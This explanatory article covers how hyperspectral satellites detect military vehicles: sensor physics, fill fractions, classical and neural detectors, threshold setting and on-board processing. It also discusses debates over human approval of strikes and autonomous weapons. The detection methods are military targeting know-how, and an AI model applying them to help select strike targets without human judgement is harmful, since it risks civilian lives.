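# Finding military targets in hyperspectral satellite images with AI, and the dispute over human approval of strikes

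## What a hyperspectral satellite records, and how a detection leads to a strike

A hyperspectral sensor on a satellite, aircraft or drone records the light from each patch of ground in many narrow, adjoining wavelength bands, often a hundred or more. Geologists use the images to look for minerals, and agronomists use them to judge the health of crops. Armed forces are interested because paint, canvas and netting reflect light differently from grass and leaves. Software can therefore search an image for the materials of a military vehicle, even a vehicle that an analyst would miss in an ordinary photograph.

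People disagree about what should happen once the software flags something. Some hold that a person must approve each strike. Others hold that people should control where the system may operate, against what, and for how long, but need not always approve each strike. Both positions rest partly on what the satellite can measure, which is well short of what is needed to establish that a tank is present.

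### Sunlight, signatures and the data cube

Most hyperspectral sensors supply no light of their own. They work with sunlight that the ground reflects, and every material reflects some wavelengths better than others. The share that it reflects at each wavelength, drawn as a curve, is its spectral signature. Shaw and Burke (2003), in *Spectral Imaging for Remote Sensing*, a tutorial from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, write the basic relation as a product:

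$$L_s(\lambda) = L_i(\lambda)\,\rho(\lambda)$$

Here $L_i$ is the light that falls on the scene at wavelength $\lambda$, $\rho$ is the material's reflectance (a number between 0 and 1), and $L_s$ is the light that comes back. Anyone who knows $L_i$ can divide $L_s$ by it to get $\rho$, then compare $\rho$ with a library of known materials. The sensors in the tutorial cover 0.4 to 2.5 micrometres, from visible blue to the shortwave infrared, in bands about 10 nanometres wide, a range wide enough for roughly 210 bands.

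The satellite usually records its image one line of ground at a time, with each line running across its path. A grating or similar device spreads the light from each point on the line into its wavelengths, and a flat array of detectors records position along one side and wavelength along the other. The satellite's motion brings the next line into view. The stacked lines form a block of numbers called the data cube, with two dimensions for position on the ground and one for wavelength. A slice of the cube at one wavelength is a grey picture of the whole scene, and the values for one pixel across all wavelengths are that pixel's spectrum.

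A black-and-white (panchromatic) image has one broad band, and a colour photograph has three. A multispectral image has a handful of bands or a few more, usually with gaps between them. There is no fixed border between multispectral and hyperspectral. *Hyperspectral Imagery* (Pabich, 2002), a US Air Force officer's survey of military uses, mentions a definition that requires only 16 contiguous bands, but settles on 100 for its own purposes. Thermal images instead record the heat that objects give off. An executive at the satellite firm Maxar said in Photonics Focus' *Satellite warriors* that an ordinary satellite image can show that a plant has eight blast furnaces, and a thermal image can show that three of them are on. Radar satellites send out radio pulses and record the echo, so they work at night and through cloud. The echo depends on an object's form and electrical properties and does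 not reveal its colour.

The word "signature" is a little misleading. Pabich wrote that the curve is unique to each material, but Shaw and Burke treat that as an early hypothesis that measurements did not support, because paint fades, surfaces get dirty, nearby objects throw coloured light, and a deciduous forest has a different spectrum in autumn than in June. Across many pixels of vehicle paint in one scene, they found that the shape of the curve stayed fairly constant while its height varied a lot. Some of the more successful detectors therefore give more weight to shape than to brightness.

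Manolakis, Marden and Shaw (2003), in *Hyperspectral Image Processing for Automatic Target Detection Applications*, show why many bands still help. They compared 37 pixels of a vehicle with 8,232 pixels of trees. The two sets of values overlapped completely at both 0.7 and 1.25 micrometres, so neither band alone was enough to distinguish vehicle from tree. Plotting the two bands against each other separated the vehicle pixels from the tree pixels.

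### Bands, pixel size and signal

Narrow bands cost light. An instrument that splits the light from one pixel into $K$ bands leaves each detector with about $1/K$ of it, and the signal sinks towards the noise. For a sensor whose own noise is the limit, Shaw and Burke give the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) as

$$\text{SNR}^2 \propto \frac{d^2 \times \text{GSD}^3}{v \times K}$$

where $d$ is the diameter of the telescope, $v$ the speed over the ground and GSD, the ground sample distance, the side of one pixel on the ground. The cube is the important part. A larger pixel gathers light from a larger area, which accounts for two of the three factors, and it also stays in view longer as the sensor passes. Halve the side of the pixel, leave everything else alone, and the signal-to-noise ratio falls to about a third. A satellite cannot choose to fly slower, and a larger telescope is expensive to put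 in orbit, so designers tend to give up pixel size.

Shaw and Burke calculate this trade-off for hypothetical sensors with the same telescope, speed and number of detectors. A panchromatic sensor has 0.3 m pixels and a signal-to-noise ratio of 100, and covers 30 square kilometres an hour. A sensor with 100 bands can cover the same area per hour with 1 m pixels and a ratio of 10 in each band, or ten times the area with 3 m pixels and a ratio of 32. Software can recover much of the lost signal by combining the bands, but not the lost detail. Hyperion, a civilian instrument that NASA launched in 2000, had 220 bands and 30 m pixels.

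### A vehicle inside a pixel

Take a vehicle 7 m long and 3.5 m wide, about the size of a tank's hull. It covers 24.5 square metres. The share of a pixel's ground area that a target covers is its fill fraction, and for this vehicle it comes out as follows:

| Pixel side | Pixel area | Largest fill fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 900 m² | about 2.7% |
| 10 m | 100 m² | 24.5% |
| 5 m | 25 m² | 70% |

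The last figure is lower than dividing the vehicle's area by the pixel's would suggest, because the 7 m vehicle is longer than the 5 m pixel. If the vehicle is square to the grid, at most 5 by 3.5 m of it lies in any one pixel. If it is diagonal, it could cover a few percentage points more of the pixel. All three figures are best cases. A vehicle centred where four 10 m pixels meet fills only about 6% of each.

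The rest of the pixel is grass, soil or road, and the sensor combines the light from all of it. In the simplest model, a mixed pixel's spectrum is the average of the spectra of its materials, weighted by area. Suppose that at some infrared wavelength the paint reflects 10% of the light and the surrounding grass 50%. A 10 m pixel containing the whole vehicle would then read about 40%, clearly below the grass. A 30 m pixel would read 48.9%, a drop that a patch of drier grass might also cause. *Multiple Sub-Pixel Target Detection for Hyperspectral Imaging Systems* (Addabbo, Fiscante and colleagues, 2023) starts from the premise that most hyperspectral sensors have pixels too coarse for a target to fill.

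A hyperspectral satellite usually detects a target by its material rather than its shape. An analyst needs many pixels on a vehicle to recognise its outline, but a spectral detector can in principle work with a single pixel. Manolakis and colleagues give the example of a life jacket at sea, which is too small to make out but so different in colour from the water that software can still find it. They argue that spectral detection also helps find vehicles under foliage or camouflage nets, where length and width are no longer reliable clues. Some light from the vehicle must still reach the sensor, so the method cannot detect a vehicle under a barn roof.

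The officer who later has to approve a strike is also affected, because nobody can look at two hundred bands at once. Shaw and Burke describe computer processing as an essential step before anyone can view the data properly. The officer sees a picture with certain pixels highlighted in colour. This is the software's result, and the officer has no photograph of a tank to compare it with unless another sensor has taken one.

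### Cloud, darkness and haze

A sensor that depends on reflected sunlight does not work at night. Manolakis and colleagues note that designers can solve this by extending the sensor's range to thermal infrared wavelengths, 8 to 14 micrometres, where materials emit more radiation than they reflect.

Cloud is harder. Pabich suggests that a thermal hyperspectral sensor could "see through" it if software estimated the cloud's own radiation and subtracted it, but he concedes that the physics is very challenging, and thick cloud leaves little signal from the ground to recover. He also reports that the US Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board saw great potential in hyperspectral imagery but judged it insufficient by itself as a primary source of real-time intelligence, because of limits such as cloud. That judgement is more than twenty years old, and sensors and processors have improved since then,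 but cloud is still an obstacle.

Haze and humidity are harder to notice, because the image still looks usable. The air filters sunlight on its way down and again after it reflects off the ground. It also scatters some sunlight into the sensor before that light reaches the ground. Scattered light gives shadows a bluish tint, so the same paint looks a different colour in shade than in sun. Conditions vary widely. Shaw and Burke contrast a dry rural atmosphere with 23 km of visibility and a humid urban one with 5 km of visibility and about ten times the water vapour.

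Atmospheric correction estimates reflectance on the ground from the light measured at the sensor. The software estimates how much water vapour and haze lay over the scene, partly from the bands on either side of the wavelengths that water vapour absorbs, and then removes their effect. It discards the bands where water absorbs nearly all the light. Kolodner (2007), in *An Automated Target Detection System for Hyperspectral Imaging Sensors*, describes a system that instead leaves the image uncorrected and uses weather data to predict how each library signature would appear at the sensor through that day's air. With either method, a wrong estimate of the atmosphere makes the target's curve differ from the library's for reasons unrelated to the target.

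### From green paint to an enemy tank

Military analysts distinguish detection (something of possible interest is here), recognition (it belongs to a class, such as tanks) and identification (it is a particular type of tank). A spectral match doesn't fit neatly into this scheme, because it can indicate a fairly specific material without showing what the object is.

Suppose the software reports that a pixel contains a certain green paint. Before concluding that it shows an enemy tank, someone has to establish that the paint is on a vehicle rather than a shed or a fuel drum, that the vehicle is a tank, and that it belongs to the enemy. They also have to rule out a wreck or a decoy and confirm that the tank has not driven away since the satellite passed. The spectrum may help identify a decoy if it is made of different materials from a real tank. For the other checks, the analyst needs shape,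 movement, location and other intelligence.

Analysts work this way with other sensors too. Photonics Focus reports that Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control researcher, concluded in February 2022 that Russia was about to invade Ukraine. Satellite radar images showed that armoured vehicles near Belgorod had moved from parking areas into a line on the road. He combined the images with a TikTok video and a traffic jam shown on Google Maps at 3:30 a.m. The reporters he called thought the radar image alone looked blurry.

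Three numbers describe how well a detector works. Detection probability is the share of real targets that it flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of non-target pixels that it flags. Precision is the share of its alerts that are real targets. The operator sets a threshold for how close a match must be, and a looser threshold raises both the detection probability and the false-alarm rate.

Precision matters most to whoever receives the alerts, and it can be poor even when the other two measures look excellent. An image of 100,000 pixels, the order of magnitude that Manolakis and colleagues give for one data cube, might contain ten target pixels. In that image, a detector that finds 90% of targets and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other pixels will produce nine true alerts and about a hundred false ones, a precision of roughly 8%. Manolakis and colleagues point out that an error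 in one pixel out of a thousand would not matter in a crop survey, because the reader only wants to know whether the field as a whole is healthy.

### The targeting cycle

US forces commonly divide the process from a first sighting to a strike and its aftermath into six steps. Software can be used in each.

| Step | What has to happen | Where software may act |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Notice a possible target | Flags pixels or objects in sensor data |
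| Fix | Settle where it is and what it is | Directs a second sensor to the spot, labels the object |
| Track | Keep its position current | Follows it from frame to frame in video or radar |
| Target | Decide whether to strike, with what, and at what risk to civilians | Ranks candidates, proposes a weapon, estimates damage |
| Engage | Release and guide the weapon | Steers it and, in an autonomous weapon, selects the target |
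| Assess | Judge the effect and whether to strike again | Compares images from before and after |

A hyperspectral satellite is useful almost entirely for the step in the first row. It records a scene and moves on, so it cannot follow a moving vehicle, and its pixels are seldom fine enough to identify the vehicle. The data also take time to transfer and process. An undated primer from CSIS, a Washington think tank, gives a rule of thumb of about a terabyte per hour of commercial hyperspectral footage. A commander who wants to strike a mobile target therefore needs another sensor for the second and third steps.

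Intelligence analysts call this handover "tipping and cueing" because a tip from one source cues a closer look by another. Rooms full of people used to do this work. The Maxar executive told Photonics Focus that it now happens at massive scale and "sometimes with no human intervention at all". BlackSky, another satellite company, identifies likely combat from heat signatures in public satellite data, then automatically sends its own visible-light satellites to photograph the location. None of these steps fires a weapon, but software may have chosen both the location and the closer image before an officer looks at a candidate.

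### In, on and out of the loop

The dispute over approval is mostly about the fourth and fifth steps, and three terms describe a person's role in them. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each strike before it goes ahead. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon is an autonomous weapon system, which selects and attacks targets after activation without further human action.

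The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, uses nearly the same scheme, except that its "human in the loop" category allows one human choice to cover several targets. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the category covers weapons that engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It includes some "fire and forget" missiles, which home in by themselves on what a person has picked. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" for all weapons, but a later Congressional Research Service brief (2026) says this does not amount to a human in the loop. A commander can exercise judgement by deciding when, where and how to use a weapon that then picks its own targets.

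Other governments do not have to accept these terms, and there is no agreed international definition of "autonomous weapons". *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) treats this lack of agreement as a critical gap. At the UN talks in Geneva in March 2026, several states used different wording again, pressing for a binding requirement of "context-appropriate human judgment and control" (Lieber Institute, *Human Responsibility Retained*, 2026).

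Even with a settled definition, an outsider may struggle to tell which kind of system carried out an attack. Homeland Security Newswire's opinion piece *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* describes a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Investigators found cameras and an Nvidia chip in it but apparently no antenna for a human operator, so Ukrainian air defence commanders inferred that it had guided itself. The drone had ordinary cameras, and the piece does not mention satellite detection.

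A decision-support system, by contrast, proposes or ranks targets and leaves the order to strike to a person. The same detection software can display its results to an officer or send them straight to a weapon. The difference matters in American policy because Directive 3000.09 does not apply to unarmed platforms or to systems that are not weapon systems. On a plain reading, it covers neither a hyperspectral satellite nor the software that turns its detections into a ranked list, however heavily a commander relies on that list.

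## How software finds a target in a spectrum

Detection software first corrects the image for the effects of the atmosphere, then estimates what ordinary ground looks like in the scene. It scores each pixel by how closely it resembles the target, flags those above a threshold, and joins neighbouring flagged pixels into alerts. Many of the standard scoring formulas began in radar research. Recent work often replaces them with neural networks, but researchers still compare new networks with the old formulas, and one network from 2026 has an old formula built into its training.

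### From radiance to reflectance

A hyperspectral sensor measures radiance, roughly the light that reaches it from one direction. The correction step has to turn this into reflectance. Shen, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *SCDM-HTD*, a paper on a new detector, write a pixel's radiance as a sum of three parts:

$$L(\lambda) = G(\lambda)\,\rho(\lambda) + G_s(\lambda)\,\rho_s(\lambda) + A(\lambda)$$

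The light reaching the sensor has three parts. The first comes from the patch of ground itself. The patch has reflectance $\rho$, and $G$ is the strength of the light it would send to the sensor if it reflected perfectly. The second part comes from the surroundings, which have their own reflectance $\rho_s$ and strength $G_s$. The third part, $A$, is sunlight that the air scatters into the sensor. Correction software estimates $G$, $G_s$ and $A$ and solves for $\rho$. An error in this correction carries through to every later step.

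Manolakis and colleagues took their main example from HYDICE, an airborne sensor that flew over the US Army's Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland in August 1995. They discarded the bands that water vapour spoils, keeping 144 of the 210. Each pixel is then a list of 144 numbers, written as a vector $\mathbf{x}$ with $K = 144$ entries, and can be pictured as a point in a space with one axis per band. Pixels of similar ground form a cloud of points in that space. The detector has to distinguish a target from a background pixel that lies far from the rest of its cloud.

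### The mixing model

The area-weighted average that describes a mixed pixel is known as the linear mixing model:

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{k=1}^{M} a_k \mathbf{s}_k + \mathbf{w}, \qquad a_k \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{M} a_k = 1$$

$M$ is the number of materials, $\mathbf{s}_k$ the spectrum of material $k$, $a_k$ the share of the pixel's area that it covers, and $\mathbf{w}$ the noise. For a search, it is enough to separate the target from everything else:

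$$\mathbf{x} = a\,\mathbf{s} + (1-a)\,\mathbf{b} + \mathbf{w}$$

Here $\mathbf{s}$ is the target signature, $\mathbf{b}$ is the spectrum of the background in that pixel, and $a$ is the fill fraction. As $a$ rises from 0 to 1, the pixel's spectrum moves in a straight line from the background cloud towards the target signature.

The model holds when light reflects off one material and goes straight to the sensor. According to Manolakis and colleagues, it fails for mineral grains in soil, because light bounces from grain to grain and the spectra combine in a more complicated way. The assumption probably also fails to some degree for a vehicle under branches, because some of the light reaching its paint has already passed through leaves or bounced off them.

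### What ordinary ground looks like

The software describes the background with two quantities. The mean $\boldsymbol\mu$ is the average reflectance in each band. The covariance matrix $\boldsymbol\Gamma$ is a $K \times K$ table with each band's variance (the standard deviation squared) on the diagonal, and each other entry measures how strongly two bands rise and fall together. Neighbouring bands in vegetation usually rise and fall together, so a pixel that is bright in one and dark in the next is suspicious even if neither value is unusual by itself.

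With 144 bands, $\boldsymbol\Gamma$ has 10,440 distinct entries, and the software has to estimate all of them from pixels. Manolakis and colleagues report that using three times as many pixels as bands, here 432, lowers detection performance by about 3 decibels, which is like halving the power of the target's signal. A larger sample reduces this loss but includes more kinds of ground, such as forest and car park, and an average over both describes neither well.

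The sample usually comes from the image the software is searching. This is convenient because targets are so rare that nearly every pixel is background. But if the image contains a long column of vehicles, the software can treat their paint as part of the normal variation, which lowers their scores.

### The matched filter and ACE

Suppose that the analyst has the target's signature $\mathbf{s}$, from a library or from a vehicle in an earlier image. The matched filter scores how far a pixel departs from the background mean in the direction of that signature:

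$$D_{\mathrm{MF}}(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{(\mathbf{s}-\boldsymbol\mu)^T\boldsymbol\Gamma^{-1}(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol\mu)}{(\mathbf{s}-\boldsymbol\mu)^T\boldsymbol\Gamma^{-1}(\mathbf{s}-\boldsymbol\mu)}$$

The superscript $T$ turns a column of numbers into a row, so that multiplying it by another column gives a single number. Multiplying by $\boldsymbol\Gamma^{-1}$, the inverse of the covariance matrix, gives less weight to directions in which the background varies a lot and more to directions in which it varies little. The corresponding change of coordinates, called "whitening", stretches and squeezes the space until the background cloud is a ball with a spread of one in every direction.

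The denominator only sets the scale. A pixel at the background mean scores 0, and a pixel of pure target scores 1. If the mixing model holds and the rest of the pixel is average background, the score equals the fraction of the pixel that the target fills.

ACE, the adaptive cosine estimator, uses the same ingredients but also divides by the pixel's own distance from the background:

$$D_{\mathrm{ACE}}(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{\left[(\mathbf{s}-\boldsymbol\mu)^T\boldsymbol\Gamma^{-1}(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol\mu)\right]^2}{\left[(\mathbf{s}-\boldsymbol\mu)^T\boldsymbol\Gamma^{-1}(\mathbf{s}-\boldsymbol\mu)\right]\left[(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol\mu)^T\boldsymbol\Gamma^{-1}(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol\mu)\right]}$$

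This score is the squared cosine of the angle between the pixel and the target, measured from the background mean in the whitened space. It is 1 when they lie in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, regardless of their distance from the mean. Some papers, including *Multi-Target Multiple Instance Learning for Hyperspectral Target Detection* (2019), leave the cosine unsquared, so scores from different papers are not always comparable.

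The matched filter assumes that the background varies by the same amount whether or not a target is present. But in a mixed pixel, the target covers some of the background, so less is left to vary. ACE allows for this by treating the amount of variation in each pixel as unknown. It assumes only that the pattern of variation across the bands matches the rest of the scene.

### A two-band example

In a simple example, an image has only two bands. The background has a mean of (0.20, 0.40) and standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.04, and the bands are uncorrelated. The target's signature is (0.30, 0.20), so it is brighter than the background in the first band and darker in the second.

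Whitening here only requires subtracting the mean and then dividing each band by its standard deviation. The target becomes (0.10/0.02, −0.20/0.04) = (5, −5), which is five standard deviations from the background in each band. Its squared length is 25 + 25 = 50, which is the denominator of the matched filter.

A quarter of pixel A is target, and the rest is ground slightly brighter than average, about (0.213, 0.427). Pixel B contains no target, only something bright, perhaps a patch of dry soil.

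| Step | Pixel A | Pixel B |
|---|---|---|
| Reflectance | (0.235, 0.37) | (0.28, 0.44) |
| Minus the background mean | (0.035, −0.03) | (0.08, 0.04) |
| In standard deviations | (1.75, −0.75) | (4, 1) |
| Product with the target (5, −5) | 8.75 + 3.75 = 12.5 | 20 − 5 = 15 |
| Matched filter | 12.5 / 50 = **0.25** | 15 / 50 = **0.30** |
| Squared distance from the background | 3.0625 + 0.5625 = 3.625 | 16 + 1 = 17 |
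| ACE | 12.5² / (50 × 3.625) = **0.86** | 15² / (50 × 17) = **0.26** |

The matched filter estimates exactly how much of pixel A the target fills, but still scores pixel B, a patch of soil, higher. Any threshold low enough to detect the target therefore also flags the soil. ACE scores pixel A far higher than pixel B.

The matched filter and ACE rank the two pixels differently because only ACE includes a pixel's difference from the background in directions other than the target's. Pixel A lies 1.77 standard deviations from the background along the target's direction and 0.71 sideways, which puts it about 22 degrees off the target's direction. Pixel B lies 2.12 along the target's direction and 3.54 sideways, or about 59 degrees off. The matched filter measures only the part along the target's direction, so it scores pixel B higher, even though that part is a small share of pixel B's total difference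 from the background. ACE compares that part with the total difference, so pixel B's large sideways part lowers its score below pixel A's.

ACE's weakness is that it can give a high score to a pixel that barely differs from the average background. A pixel at (0.202, 0.396) is only a tenth of a standard deviation from that average in each band, but it lies exactly in the target's direction, so its ACE score is a perfect 1, while its matched filter score is 0.02. With two bands, if the background is normally distributed, about a quarter of ordinary pixels would score at least as high on ACE as pixel A. ACE needs many bands to avoid this. With 144 bands, there are far more directions in which a pixel can differ, and the average ACE score of pure background falls from 1/2 to 1/144. An operator can also require a pixel to pass both the ACE and matched filter tests.

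The matched filter is the better choice for some targets. *Multi-Target Multiple Instance Learning* recommends it when a target's spectrum has much the same shape as the background's and differs mainly in brightness. Camouflage paint that imitates foliage well might be such a target.

### When no signature is known

An analyst may not know what paint the enemy uses, or may be searching for a vehicle that nobody has measured. Anomaly detection drops the signature and asks only how unusual a pixel is. The standard method is the Reed-Xiaoli or RX detector, after I. S. Reed and Xiaoli Yu:

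$$D_{\mathrm{RX}}(\mathbf{x}) = (\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol\mu)^T\boldsymbol\Gamma^{-1}(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol\mu)$$

The RX score is a pixel's squared distance from the background mean in the whitened space. In the example, it is 3.6 for pixel A and 17 for pixel B. In a normally distributed background, about one pixel in six would score at least as high as A, and about two in ten thousand at least as high as B. RX would therefore report the soil (B) and miss the target (A), which is correct behavior for RX because the soil is the more unusual pixel. A list of anomalies from a real scene will likewise include tin roofs, ponds and greenhouses.

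The disadvantage of not knowing a target's signature grows with the number of bands. The average RX score of pure background equals the number of bands, and its standard deviation is the square root of twice that number. With 144 bands, background pixels score 144 on average, with a standard deviation of about 17. A target at a squared distance of 50 raises the score by 50, or about three standard deviations. With a matched filter, which uses the target's signature, the same target stands out by about seven standard deviations.

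### From score to alert

The score map contains a number for every pixel, and someone has to choose the threshold at which a pixel counts as a detection. Engineers fix a false-alarm rate they can tolerate and then look for the highest detection probability at that rate. Minimising total errors doesn't work, as Manolakis and colleagues point out, because targets are so rare that calling every pixel background may produce the fewest errors. Software that adjusts its threshold from scene to scene to hold the false-alarm rate steady is called a constant-false-alarm-rate detector.

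For the matched filter, the trade-off has a simple form if the background is normally distributed. Manolakis and colleagues give it for targets that fill a pixel. If the background varies as much in mixed pixels as elsewhere, it extends to a fill fraction $a$:

$$P_D = Q\!\left(Q^{-1}(P_{FA}) - a\Delta\right)$$

$P_D$ is the detection probability and $P_{FA}$ is the false-alarm rate. $Q(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$, and $Q^{-1}$ is its inverse. $\Delta$ is the distance between target and background in the whitened space. In the example, it is $\sqrt{50}$, or about 7.1.

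If the operator accepts one false alarm in 10,000 pixels, the threshold has to be about 0.53. Nearly every target that fills its pixel passes, but only about 3% of targets that fill a quarter of a pixel do. To find 90% of these quarter-pixel targets at the same false-alarm rate, $\Delta$ would have to be about 20. Additional bands can supply some of that distance, but only if the target differs from the background in those bands. A tank-sized vehicle can fill at most about a quarter of a 10 m pixel, so this case is not unusually hard for a satellite.

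Real backgrounds don't fit the formula's assumptions exactly. Manolakis and colleagues found that the HYDICE scene had more extreme pixels than a normal distribution predicts, so the theory underestimated how many false alarms ACE would produce at scores above 0.1. A distribution with heavier tails fitted better. Checking the threshold by counting false alarms is also difficult. By their rule of thumb, estimating a rate $p$ takes at least $10/p$ pixels, so verifying a rate of one in a million would take at least ten million background pixels, or about a hundred images of 100,000 pixels each.

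Setting the threshold is partly a military decision, because an officer who reviews only the flagged pixels cannot reconsider the others.

The last step is to join flagged pixels that touch, so that one lorry produces one alert. The software can also discard groups far too large to be a vehicle. Grouping is least useful in coarse images, where a second piece of evidence would be most valuable. At 1 m, a vehicle 7 m by 3.5 m covers about two dozen pixels, so a lone flagged pixel is probably an error. At 10 m, a vehicle may produce only one flagged pixel. Manolakis and colleagues warn that looking for similar pixels nearby is a problematic way to confirm isolated targets.

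### Networks that learn from labelled pixels

The formulas so far assume one signature and a background that a mean and a covariance matrix describe reasonably well. A neural network can learn a more complicated boundary between target and background, and it can handle a target whose spectrum varies if its training examples include the variation. These examples are hard to get, and an analyst may have only one spectrum of a new vehicle's paint. Much of the difference between network designs is in how they make up for the shortage.

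The most direct approach is to train a model on labelled pixels of real targets. Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) did this with drone images in *Benchmarking Deep Learning and Statistical Target Detection Methods for PFM-1 Landmine Detection*. The images showed inert PFM-1s, which are small plastic landmines. Their network takes the 272-band spectrum of a single pixel, passes it through a layer of 128 units and then one of 64, and outputs the estimated probability that the pixel shows a mine. It has no information about neighbouring pixels.

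Lekhak and colleagues trained the model on the part of the scene with five of the mines and tested it on the part with the other two. They compared it with four classical detectors, including ACE and the matched filter. The seven mines covered only 248 pixels, while the training area had 305,000. To deal with this imbalance, they weighted errors on mine pixels more heavily than errors on background pixels during training.

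Giving the few labelled examples more weight doesn't make them more varied. The mines in both parts of the scene lay under the same sky and on the same sort of ground, and were imaged by the same sensor. The method relies on later targets looking like the labelled ones. The image also had pixels 1.3 cm wide, so each mine covered dozens of them. A satellite image doesn't provide that many pure target pixels.

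A spectral-spatial network also receives the pixels around the one it is scoring. It often uses convolution, in which small filters slide across neighbouring values and respond to patterns such as edges. It can learn that a vehicle is a compact patch with a boundary, while a change in soil tends to be gradual. Shen and colleagues describe one design that compensates for the shortage of hyperspectral examples by learning shapes from sharp colour photographs of similar small objects, then applying what it learned to hyperspectral images. This design assumes that the target has a recognisable shape at the sensor's resolution, which a tank does not have in an image with 30 m pixels.

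### Borrowed and synthetic examples

Siamese networks don't need many examples of the target because they learn to judge whether two spectra come from the same material. The designer feeds two spectra through two copies of the same network and trains it to produce similar outputs when the materials match and different outputs when they don't. The training pairs can come from crops, roofs and roads, which already have thousands of labelled pixels. To search for a new target, the software compares each pixel with the one target spectrum it has. This assumes that what the network learned from fields and roads will also work for military paint. Shen and colleagues use the term "domain drift" for the risk that training in one setting won't fit the next.

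Other designers create training targets by using the mixing model to blend the known signature into background pixels from the image, which gives them as many targets as they like. Several transformer detectors are trained on targets made this way. A transformer compares every element of a sequence with every other, so given a spectrum, it can learn that a dip at one wavelength matters only if there is a rise at another. For their Siamese transformer, Shen and colleagues first extract pixels likely to be pure background and then mix the target spectrum into them at random. Another transformer detector treats all the original pixels as background.

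If the mixing model used to create synthetic targets is wrong for a vehicle under trees, the network will learn from thousands of wrong examples. Labeling every original pixel as background also mislabels any real targets in the image, but this does little harm if they are very rare.

Autoencoders need no target examples. An autoencoder is a network that compresses each spectrum to a few numbers and then rebuilds the spectrum from them. If it has learned mainly from background, it rebuilds background more accurately than targets, so the rebuilding error can serve as a detection score. The method is similar to RX, but it uses a learned description of the background instead of a mean and a covariance matrix.

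### The Mamba and diffusion detectors of 2026

Comparing every element with every other becomes expensive for long sequences, because doubling the length quadruples the work. A state-space model reads the sequence once and keeps a running summary. At each step, it updates the summary and produces an output:

$$\mathbf{h}_t = \bar{\mathbf{A}}\,\mathbf{h}_{t-1} + \bar{\mathbf{B}}\,\mathbf{x}_t, \qquad \mathbf{y}_t = \mathbf{C}\,\mathbf{h}_t$$

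Here $\mathbf{x}_t$ is the element at step $t$, $\mathbf{h}_t$ is the summary and $\mathbf{y}_t$ is the output. The matrices $\bar{\mathbf{A}}$, $\bar{\mathbf{B}}$ and $\mathbf{C}$ control what the model keeps, adds and reads out. In the version called Mamba, part of this control depends on the input, so the model can ignore elements that don't matter. The amount of computation grows only in proportion to the length of the sequence. *HTD-Mamba* (2024) had already applied Mamba to finding targets in hyperspectral images.

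Gong, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Aligned Spectral Mamba*, combine it with few-shot learning, which means training a system to work from very few examples. They first train a transformer on an aerial image of Chikusei, Japan, with 128 bands and 14 types of land cover. In each exercise, the network receives two examples of each of ten types and sorts other pixels among those types. They then freeze the transformer and attach a small Mamba module. Only this module and the final classifier later adapt to a new scene.

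The module works on patches of 5 by 5 pixels. One branch separates the spectrum's smooth overall trend from its sharper features, which are assumed to identify the material. The other uses Mamba to scan the patch's 25 pixels, a sequence so short that Mamba probably saves only a modest amount of computation over a transformer. Because they have so few field examples of the target, Gong and colleagues also use a laboratory spectrum. The software's internal representation of the target is 70% the average of the field examples and 30% the laboratory measurement, which limits how much one dirty or badly lit example can distort it.

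When a new image arrives, the software scores it, labels the top 5% of pixels as targets and the bottom 5% as background, and retrains the small module on those labels for 50 rounds. The weakest assumption in the design is that the top 5% are targets. In a 100,000-pixel image with ten target pixels, the top 5% is 5,000 pixels, and at least 4,990 of them are background. In a small benchmark crop with a few dozen target pixels, a smaller share of the target labels would be wrong, but still most of them. The method might suit a crowded airfield better than a wide search of farmland, where it would train on thousands of unusual field pixels mislabeled as vehicles.

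Shen and colleagues use diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. In this technique, a developer adds random noise to data in small steps and trains a network to remove it. In their design, the data are scores, one per pixel, and the network receives the pixel's spectrum as a guide. To search an image, the software starts from pure noise and refines it into a map of scores.

The training data come from the scene itself. Shen and colleagues use every original pixel as a background example, and from each one they create a target example by blending in the target signature at a share between 60% and 100%. This deals with the shortage of target examples, but it leaves out pixels with smaller target shares, which are the hardest to detect. Pixel A, at 25%, would fall well below the training range, as would any tank in a 10 m pixel.

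The network also needs a target signature. For one of the four test scenes, all recorded from aircraft, Shen and colleagues used a laboratory measurement. For the other three, they used the pixel closest to the average of the known targets in the same image. They also tuned one training setting separately for each scene, choosing the value that gave the best results. Picking the pixel and tuning the setting this way both require knowing where the targets are, so an operator searching new territory for an unknown number of vehicles could do neither.

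Shen and colleagues also tried the usual diffusion training, which trains the network only to recover the original scores, and it did worse in all four scenes. The network did nearly as well as the full version when they trained it only with a rule that pushes the output towards 0 for background and 1 for targets. They took this rule from constrained energy minimisation, a classical detector that keeps its average output over the scene as low as possible while holding the output for the target signature at 1. Manolakis and colleagues had shown that this detector becomes the matched filter once the software subtracts the mean from the data. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from an old idea about targets and background rather than from diffusion itself.

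Classical detectors are still useful. In *Is there a best hyperspectral detection algorithm?*, Manolakis argued that simple detectors such as the matched filter and ACE, properly used, may be good enough for practical purposes. He added that even if somebody found a better one, there might never be enough data to prove it. That objection still largely applies to the networks of 2026, because their developers test them on a handful of small images, some with fewer than twenty target pixels.

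### Running a detector in orbit

Sending every image to the ground to be searched takes time. A satellite that runs the detector on board can send only the alerts. If the detector flags 100 pixels out of 100,000, sending their full spectra takes about a thousandth of the data in the whole image. The on-board computer has limited power and memory, so the detection process has to be cut back at nearly every step.

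Kolodner's system skips atmospheric correction of the image and adjusts the library signatures instead. This saves work because a library may have a few hundred signatures, while an image has 100,000 pixels or more. The saving depends on an accurate weather forecast for the place the satellite is passing over.

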